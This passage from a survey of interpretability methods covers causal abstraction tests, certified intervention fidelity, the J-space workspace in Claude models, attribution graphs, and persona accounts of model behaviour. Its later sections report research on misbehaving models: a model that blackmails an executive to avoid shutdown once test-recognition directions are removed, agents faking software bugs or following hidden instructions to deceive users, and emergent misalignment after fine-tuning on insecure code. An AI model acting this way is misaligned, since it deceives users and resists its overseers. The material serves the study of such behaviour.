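The CAE also does not solve the non-linear representation dilemma. It takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still contrive one complicated enough to pass. They name three features that make this harder. The map must assign each part of the system to at most one variable, the faithfulness test penalises maps that leave out parts that matter, and setting several variables at once exposes interactions that single changes miss. The first feature gives less protection if someone may first redescribe the network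 with different variables, as the lookup-table construction does. Méloux and colleagues also note that all their higher-level accounts are deterministic and that other people might have chosen different systems and ways of breaking them.

These limits matter less for the negative results. If a measure can't detect a wrong account of a two-variable system, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence than failing it, because the hardest part of explaining a network is finding the map.

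### The price of finding rare errors

For most systems, the CAE needed only about 30 interventions to detect a broken account nearly every time. But most of the broken accounts were wrong often. To see how many more interventions are needed when errors are rare, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The broken account was correct except when the first number was the smallest, which it then ranked highest instead of lowest. In a list of ℓ different numbers in random order, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. As expected, the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. It did not depend on how complicated the transformer was.

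The arithmetic is simple. If an account is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, n random trials all miss the error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To hit it at least once with 95% probability, we need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Fraction of inputs with an error | Random trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The last row matches the earlier example of a macro-variable that predicts a model's response to 99.99% of requests. Thirty thousand trials are feasible for most models, although each trial takes more compute in a larger one. But the formula holds only if the tester draws inputs from the same distribution as the users, which is not the case when people search for the rare exceptions.

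Averaging can also hide rare errors. An account that is completely wrong on 5% of trials and right on the rest has a CAE of at most 0.05, below the 0.10 that the benchmark accepts for a correct account. In the experiment with lists, the researchers could detect rare errors because they had a correct account to compare with, and it scored close to zero. Someone studying a trained model has no such account and can't tell from an error of 0.05 whether her description is slightly off everywhere or badly wrong in a few cases, so she has to look at the individual failures.

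### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Researchers seldom decide on the number of trials in advance. They check the score after a few hundred swaps and then stop, continue or try a different circuit. This makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval misleading, because the 95% rate holds only if they check once. If they keep checking and stop as soon as the result is favourable, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

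Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value at once. A researcher can then stop at any point and still rely on the latest interval. A simple way to construct one is to divide the permitted 5% among all possible looks. The interval after n trials extends

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

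on either side of the average score, where δ is 0.05 and all scores lie between 0 and 1. The first look uses up 3.0% of the error probability, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, and the sum never exceeds 5%. After 1,000 trials the interval is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 if the researcher had committed to 1,000 trials in advance.

A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It uses a hypothetical gambler who bets that a description fails less than 10% of the time, at odds that would be fair if it failed exactly 10% of the time. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. If they do, we can reject a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, no matter when we stop testing. The confidence sequence is the set of failure rates that such bets have not yet ruled out.

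We can check this against the results for a network compared with an exact copy of itself. The betting rule limits stakes to one half, so when testing for an accuracy of at least 90%, each success multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 1.05. Multiplying the money by 20 therefore takes at least 62 successes in a row, and slightly more because the stakes start at zero. Asiaee needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% accuracy and 125 for 95%, while the simpler method needed 889 and 4,172.

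If the number of trials is fixed in advance, 29 flawless trials are enough to support a claim of 90% accuracy, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the number needed. With that freedom, certifying 99.9% accuracy would take about 6,000 trials without a failure. Betting reduces the number of trials, but it is still inversely proportional to the error rate the researcher wants to rule out.

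Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. He reduced one layer from 512 neurons to 256 by keeping those whose activity varied most, then made matching swaps in the full and reduced networks. When he swapped each remaining neuron with probability 0.1, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and he could certify at least 90% agreement after 64 trials. When he swapped each with probability 0.5, they agreed only 69% of the time. The reduced network was the same in both experiments, so an agreement score means little unless the researcher also states which interventions she sampled.

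In GPT-2 small, he certified circuits for indirect object identification, the two-name task described earlier. He started from runs on corrupted sentences, restored the activations of some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. Three heads restored 96.4% of it and thirteen heads restored 97.2%. With betting, 102 to 118 trials were enough to certify that each circuit he tried restored at least 90%. These estimates are precise, but they help little in deciding whether the circuit has three heads or thirteen, and they don't show whether the heads outside it matter.

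The method can also concentrate on suspected failures without biasing the result, by giving less weight to interventions that the researcher chose more often than her stated distribution would. But in one experiment, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 trials to show that a description's accuracy was below 70%, while a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. The description failed about 45% of the time, so failures were easy to find without a targeted search, which should help more when failures are rare. To certify an accuracy of 90%, the learning sampler needed 3,800 trials and random sampling needed 1,217.

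Researchers who test many descriptions and report the best one need a further correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of descriptions, so comparing 100 circuits with 95% confidence overall requires 99.95% confidence for each. As Asiaee says, the method still certifies only the chosen score. A perfect score from a contrived map would be easy to certify.

### Finding the inputs that a description fits

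An accuracy of 78% doesn't reveal which inputs a description fits. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out which. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find activations that seem to stand for some variable of the proposed algorithm, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if swapping those activations between them, in both directions, gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
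4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest group in which every pair is linked is too slow in general, so the procedure starts from the inputs with the most links and adds others one at a time.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a toy task that depends on three facts about a short sequence of symbols, such as whether two of the symbols differ. If we call these facts A, B and C, the right answer is "(A and B) or C". After training on 20,000 examples, the network got 99.7% of new ones right. But "(A or C) and (B or C)" always has the same value, so we can't tell from the network's answers which of the two formulas it uses.

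They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis with only one variable, the final answer. A search found this variable at one place in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%. The buckets showed why the IIA wasn't higher. "A and B" was always false in one bucket and always true in the other. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so activations that store only C look as if they store the answer.

A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the activations store only C, and A, B and C are each true half the time. If C is true in the source, the output after the swap is true, as the hypothesis predicts. If C is false in the source, the hypothesis predicts the source's value of "A and B", but the network uses the base's value. The two values agree in 10 of 16 cases. The expected IIA is therefore ½ + ½ × 10/16, or 81%, close to the observed 78%.

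Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. They could locate it almost perfectly at one place in layer 7 and less well at one in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs based on the swaps at the layer 5 location, the groups differed by whether A was true. From these two rounds they recovered the full structure, in which the network first combines A and B and then combines the result with C.

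This improves on a single score because the failures of one hypothesis suggested the next. But the researchers still had to recognise what the inputs in each bucket had in common, which was easy with three facts they had already named. The correct higher level is also less certain than for a compiled transformer. The researchers knew the formula that defined the task, but the network could have learned the other one. Locating "A and B" is good evidence for the first formula. To exclude the second, they would also have to show that "A or C" and "B or C" don't fit the network equally well, since a small network can match two algorithms at once.

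High accuracy within a bucket can also be trivial. When "A and B" is true in both inputs, the answer is true before and after any swap, so the hypothesis is bound to look right. This problem affects one of the paper's larger examples, in which the researchers searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, for the language people speak in a city. Overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", and it would do so even if the activations had nothing to do with language. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the activations don't represent language in general, but the 98% doesn't show that they represent it for English and Spanish either. Comparing each bucket's score with the score for making no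 swap would reveal this problem.

Another example is a better check because other researchers had already found the pattern by hand. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model, was given ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were linked. The bucket where the hypothesis worked contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, which matches the earlier finding that position matters most near the ends of the list. IIA was 90% on new inputs picked out by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those picked out by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

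The classifier is essential to the method. The procedure chooses each bucket for its high accuracy, so high accuracy on the inputs used to form the bucket is not evidence for the hypothesis. New inputs provide a fair test, and the confidence bounds described above could show how much to trust the result. Li and colleagues also note that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. If a description has many variables, each with its own errors, there may be no large bucket in which all of them work.

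### Adjusting the macro-structure of the training data

In all these experiments, researchers propose a higher-level description and then test it. They can also test whether a network learns a higher level by itself when its training data has one. For this they need data whose higher-level structure they control, which they can generate with a hidden Markov model. The model moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols, with probabilities that its designer sets. Researchers train the network only on the symbols, not on the hidden states.

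*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, used a hidden Markov model with an adjustable degree of macro-structure. Such an adjustment could resemble the earlier change to the four-state chain, where altering one row of the table destroyed the closed level without changing the number of states. The study trained a transformer on the emitted symbols and tracked the abstractions in its residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. The network's internal representations and how they developed changed systematically with the degree of macro-structure.

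The study describes its evidence as preliminary. Its hypothesis is that agents facing a system too complicated to model in full will learn the system's macro-level. This would predict systematic changes in the representations, but other differences between the training sets could also cause them. For example, weaker macro-structure may make the symbols harder to predict, and a network could respond to that without representing the groups. A stronger test would compare equally predictable datasets with and without a closed macro-level, then swap the supposed macro-state and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

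*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* found the probabilities of the hidden states in the last layer for some processes, but spread over several layers for others. A search for macro-variables in one layer at a time could miss probabilities that are spread out. Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on six families of hidden Markov models, three times each, and tried to recover a coarse table of transitions from their activations. The networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, yet their activations contained only partial information about the ideal observer's probabilities, and the recovered states captured only some of the true transitions. The study has a single author and the networks were very small, but it suggests that current methods may fail to recover the process behind the data even when a network predicts that data almost perfectly.

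## Intervention experiments on levels inside trained language models

Nobody knows the correct description of a commercial language model's internal workings, but researchers can still use interventions to test whether a proposed level of description predicts what the model does. They have done this for single features, patterns spread over a whole layer, and an organisation that spans most of the network.

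### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, which researchers name after what the texts that activate it have in common.

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced attribution graphs through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method:

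1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input it predicts the output of the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that process each position in the text separately.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model built from features.
3. Choose a prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns, which fix how much each position takes from earlier ones. At every layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. These differences are the error terms.
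4. Calculate how much each feature, token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output, and draw the contributions as arrows.
5. Delete whatever hardly affects the output, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. An earlier feature with activation a and connection weight w contributes a × w. Suppose two earlier features contribute 1.2 and 0.4 to a later one, and an error term contributes 0.4. The total input is 2.0, and the fifth of it that comes from the error term is unexplained.

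One graph is for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It contains the circuit Amodei describes, which reaches "Austin" through features for Texas. If the model uses this circuit, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activations of the Texas features with those of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state. But the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so "first find the state, then its capital" is an incomplete description even for this prompt.

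Attribution graphs can also count against a plausible higher-level account. When someone asks Haiku how it added 36 and 59, its answer describes carrying the one. That method would also give the right sum, but the model doesn't use it. In the graph, some features estimate the rough size of the sum, others work out its last digit, and the two results combine to give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used their own judgement of what was satisfying, and the cases they published are successes, which makes the level seem to work better than it generally does.

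The error terms measure more directly what the features omit. They have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't explain what produced them. Their influence on the output matters, not their size, because the level can safely omit a large error that doesn't affect the answer. Some omissions don't appear in the error terms. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph can't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. The error terms also guarantee that the replacement model reproduces the original output on the chosen prompt, so evidence for the graph has to come from interventions on the original model rather than from this agreement.

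Features are less stable than they appear in the graphs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A feature can split into several narrower ones, or a narrow feature can absorb cases that a general one should cover. Features also differ between training runs that start from different random numbers. This last problem is the most serious for treating features as a real level. By Wimsatt's standard of robustness, independent methods should detect the same thing, but here even a single method can find different features in the same activations.

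The survey also covers attempts to train models whose weights, features or attention are sparse from the start. If this works, it will produce models with a readable level, but it won't show that ordinary models have one.

### Directions across a whole layer

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for a concept in the activity of a whole layer. A researcher might run a model on honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes another way, which is to fit a linear model that predicts the concept from the activations. Researchers find directions for personas in much the same way.

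To steer the model, the researcher adds αv to the activations, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the replies become more honest. If they do, she has a useful control, but she has not yet shown that v is the model's variable for honesty. Suppose later layers respond only to the activations along another direction, w. Steering then changes their response by α(w · v), which is positive for any v that points even slightly towards w. If w is (1, 0) and v is (0.1, 0.995), steering along v works even though 99% of v's squared length is irrelevant. It just needs an α ten times larger than steering along w would. A direction made by subtracting averages is likely to contain such irrelevant parts, because it includes everything that differed between the two sets of prompts.

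Steering tests only whether changing the macro-variable changes the behaviour. Woodward's conditional irrelevance also requires that nothing else affects the behaviour once the variable is held fixed, and adding the steering vector v does not test this.

Wu and colleagues look for recurring states rather than directions. For a word such as "cheese", they average the activations at every occurrence, keep the set C of neurons that stay close to their average, and count new activations as the same "chunk" if

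‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ,

where h̄_C is the average over those neurons, d is the number of neurons in the layer and Δ is the largest deviation in the training data. This is an explicit coarse-graining. A neuron that hardly ever changes would also pass the test for membership of C, whatever the word, so Wu and colleagues tune the tolerance to catch true occurrences without too many false alarms.

Wu and colleagues replaced states in a small recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time and carries a hidden state forward. It had learned sequences containing ABCD among repeated Es. Giving it the average state for A and then the letter B made it predict C. Similarly, the average state for B followed by the letter C made it predict D, and the average state for C followed by the letter D made it predict E. The hidden state and the next letter together fix such a network's output, so copying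 an exact state was certain to work. The experiment showed that an average state was good enough. Wu and colleagues report that inducing chunks in large language models also changes how they generate the associated concepts, but the objection about steering applies here too.

### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level that covers most of the network. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and that a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations with a similar function in language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

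They start from the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ for the final activations at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how much a small change in the former alters the latter. They average it over positions and over a thousand texts, to separate a general disposition to say a word from its use in one context. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final activations into scores for tokens gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

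There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce almost any activations. The J-space therefore contains only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of a layer's activations is the nearest such combination, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance.

#### Swapping one concept for another

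When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation to answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. For example, activations with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" would end up with none of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The swap left everything at right angles to the two words' directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

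The swap produced the predicted answer on 54% of 50 such two-step questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with alternatives chosen at random from the same category. Another test checked whether the same swap worked across several questions, so that replacing France with China, for example, would change the answers about capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along other directions or handles them outside the J-space.

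Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the worry that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6", because in that case both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

#### Holding the J-space fixed

The most informative experiments tested the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues first found a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations much as representation engineers do. They then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. They did this on two tasks, one in which the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it, and one in which it answered two-step questions.

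| What they swapped | Replacement item among the five likeliest outputs | Predicted answer to a two-step question came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged direction | 59% | 61% |
| remainder of the averaged direction | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance of the averaged directions in the first task and about 10–15% in the second. Someone who steered with a whole averaged direction could have succeeded without learning that a small part of it caused most of the effect.

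The last row comes close to a test of conditional irrelevance. Changing other details while holding the macro-variable fixed made little difference to the answer. But Gurnee and colleagues changed the remainder, which holds 90% or more of the variance, only along directions related to the concept, so they tested a tiny part of the ways it could differ. The result is good evidence about particular concepts in particular tasks, and weaker evidence that the J-space as a whole screens off the activations.

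#### Tasks that bypass the J-space

For other tasks, the J-space is not enough. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on essentially every trial but had little effect on continuations.

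A second experiment used the number of characters in a line, which the model needs to break lines in the right place. The model broke lines correctly while no number appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the count, number words did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for explicit reports and flexible reasoning, but not for automatic processing.

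This result also suggests that the J-space is not closed. The count must have come from activations outside it, so someone tracking only the J-space could not have predicted what would enter next. The researchers say they have not identified how information enters it.

To test which abilities depend on the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but it dropped well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 on translation and sonnet writing. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text could then hold the intermediate results.

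The division between flexible and automatic tasks is partly after the fact. Performance fell on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and few people would have called the first flexible and the second automatic in advance. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but then no experiment could contradict the claim that automatic processing bypasses it. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

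#### Structure and new predictions

The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network and the next word in the last few layers. The proposed workspace lies between these two regions, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. At each position it typically has about 25 active directions, but several may belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present in the workspace at a time.

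Some evidence for the lower boundary doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

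Only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features align with the J-space, and most of the others concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping. MLPs amplified token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. In the early workspace layers, they amplified the sparse features best aligned with the J-space even more. Gurnee and colleagues take this stronger amplification as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's real workspace, because the lens is limited to concepts with single-token names.

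They also used training to test a prediction of their account. If a model reasons with concepts that it is disposed to say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted and asked to reflect should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections after unfinished tasks, then tested it without asking for any. In cases where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 token directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test, of hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it only to 0.23.

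Removing directions also revealed behaviour that ordinary tests would have missed. In a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. This suggests that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show how often removing the same number of unrelated directions would have had the same effect.

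#### Outside criticism

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, collects responses from several experts. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but less sure of its detailed structure, parts of which may not carry over to other models. He also considered whether France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness", so that swapping the country would change the capital without any intermediate step. The difference in depth between the country and capital swaps counts against this in Claude, but in his replication the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

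Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. He also says that the lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithm. For example, knowing that "spider" comes before "8" doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the other.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. They note that feedback loops sustain the contents of the workspace in the brain, whereas a transformer has none within a single pass. They also asked for evidence of sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which the experiment with mixed countries partly provides. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, object that the workspace in the theory connects separate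 modules, and nobody has shown that language models have such modules. These objections are mostly about the comparison with brains, and the J-space could be a useful level of description even if that comparison fails.

### One account for several networks

Different networks should be able to run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva test for a shared algorithm without first specifying it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

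Their method needs a known circuit for the task in each network. Changing components outside the circuit gives a variant that should still run the same algorithm. Let A and B be the two networks and A* a variant of A. If A and B run different algorithms, A's activations should resemble those of A* more than those of B. If they run the same one, either is equally likely to be closer. Resemblance here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. After n rounds, each with one comparison from A's side and one from B's, the score is

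congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s counts how often a network was closer to its own variant. If this happens in 100 of the 200 comparisons from 100 rounds, congruity is 1. If it happens in 180, congruity is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely two algorithms were related. But the 100 variants of each algorithm all derive from one hand-coded transformer, and it would be harder to recognise an algorithm that two networks had learned independently.

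They then studied trained models on the two-name task. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit and two GPT-2 models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If the measure is reliable, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion.

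Models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. A better test would include models from one family that use different algorithms, and models from different families that use the same one. The method also assumes the circuits are correct. If a component outside the supposed circuit matters, the variant no longer runs the same algorithm.

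### Controls and rival descriptions

All the models in these experiments were trained or hand-coded, and none of the experiments used a network with random weights as a control. The missing control matters less for the J-space swaps than for the flexible maps that matched untrained networks. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the token directions from general text before they choose a hypothesis, so the directions cannot be fitted to the answers to the swaps. The control would be more useful for their measurements of structure. For example, part of the change across layers could come from the transformer's design, because each layer adds to a running total and the last layers can alter it only slightly. The control would also take little compute, since ten texts are enough to compute a working lens.

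The J-space study did use other controls. Removing random directions, or an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads, had much smaller effects than removing the ones the account identifies. Its swaps of the remainder are the clearest faithfulness test in this group, because they change what the explanation leaves out while holding fixed what it includes. Attribution graphs usefully measure omissions through their error terms, but without intervening on them. Sun and Toneva do change components outside the circuit, but they assume those components don't matter and use the changes to make variants.

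Gurnee and colleagues also compared their Jacobian lens with two older lenses. The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were final ones, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from them. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the concepts most often. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other two. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, which fits the claim that it reads intermediate results.

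These comparisons are between methods for finding the same kind of variable, so they do not show that the J-space explains anything that features cannot. Gurnee and colleagues describe the token directions as a subset of the model's features, and an attribution graph shows "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin" much as the lens shows "spider" between "webs" and "eight". Researchers could compare the two descriptions by applying both to the same prompts and counting how many interventions each predicts correctly and how many variables each uses.

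## Behaviour and persona as a level of description

Researchers can also describe a language model without referring to its parts, by the task it performs or the character it displays. These descriptions are the coarsest in the debate and the easiest to obtain, because they require only the model's replies.

### Predicting errors from the task

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend using methods from cognitive science at each of Marr's three levels. Psychologists learned a lot about the mind before they could observe the brain in any detail, and outside researchers are in a similar position with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

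At the computational level, the analysis starts from what developers train a model to do, which is to predict the next token. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that this should affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where the probability of a text is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer),

so an answer that is common in ordinary text has an advantage. Suppose a model is counting the letters in a list, and what it has worked out fits 29 and 30 equally well. If 30 is nine times as common in text, the model should favour 30 by nine to one.

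The experiments confirmed the prediction. When GPT-4 counted letters, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable sentences and 13% for improbable sequences of words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show that analysing the task can predict errors without knowledge of the weights.

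The analysis predicts which answers will be harder but not how much harder, and it can't distinguish two models that have the same training objective. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares describing a model by its objective to describing a river as gravity acting on water, a description that is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues infer a model's procedures from its patterns of error. Models that process images easily find an object with a unique feature, but they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. People show the same pattern. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process many objects at once and that objects that share features interfere with each other. This inference is less certain than the prediction about counting, because different procedures can produce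 similar errors.

They also adapted a test of unconscious associations. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when they asked it directly whether women are bad at management, but when they asked it to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often paired Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "management" and "salary". Someone who described the model's character from its direct answers would have predicted these word associations wrongly.

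### The Assistant as a character

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict many kinds of text, and during post-training its developers adjust it to behave as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, since predicting a story requires some account of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this view, we can predict an AI assistant's behaviour largely from the Assistant's traits.

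The proposal also predicts that further training on a reply to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. A nineteenth-century writer might have written both, but they are otherwise unrelated.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known result of this kind, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for programming help paired with replies that contained insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" refers to the unexpected spread of the behaviour, not to a macro-level.

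*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original measurements. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions were misaligned. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

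A single persona variable, such as how malicious the character is, would explain both results. If that variable affects replies on every subject, training that raises it will change replies on every subject. If the model had separate habits for each subject, there would be no reason for training on code to affect its opinions about dictators. A helpful character would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so training on the security-course examples need not raise the variable.

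We can make the reasoning explicit by treating each training example as evidence about the character:

odds of malicious to helpful after an example = odds before × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful).

Suppose the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a non-malicious one to write the insecure code. Three examples then make the odds about even. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

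Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as this kind of updating. The measured rates support their caution, because by this arithmetic 6,000 examples should leave no doubt that the character is malicious, yet most of the fine-tuned model's answers were not misaligned. Other characters may explain part of the gap, since a careless programmer would also write insecure code but has no reason to praise dictators.

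### Persona features and persona vectors

If a persona causes the spread, something in the activations should correspond to it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for it. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

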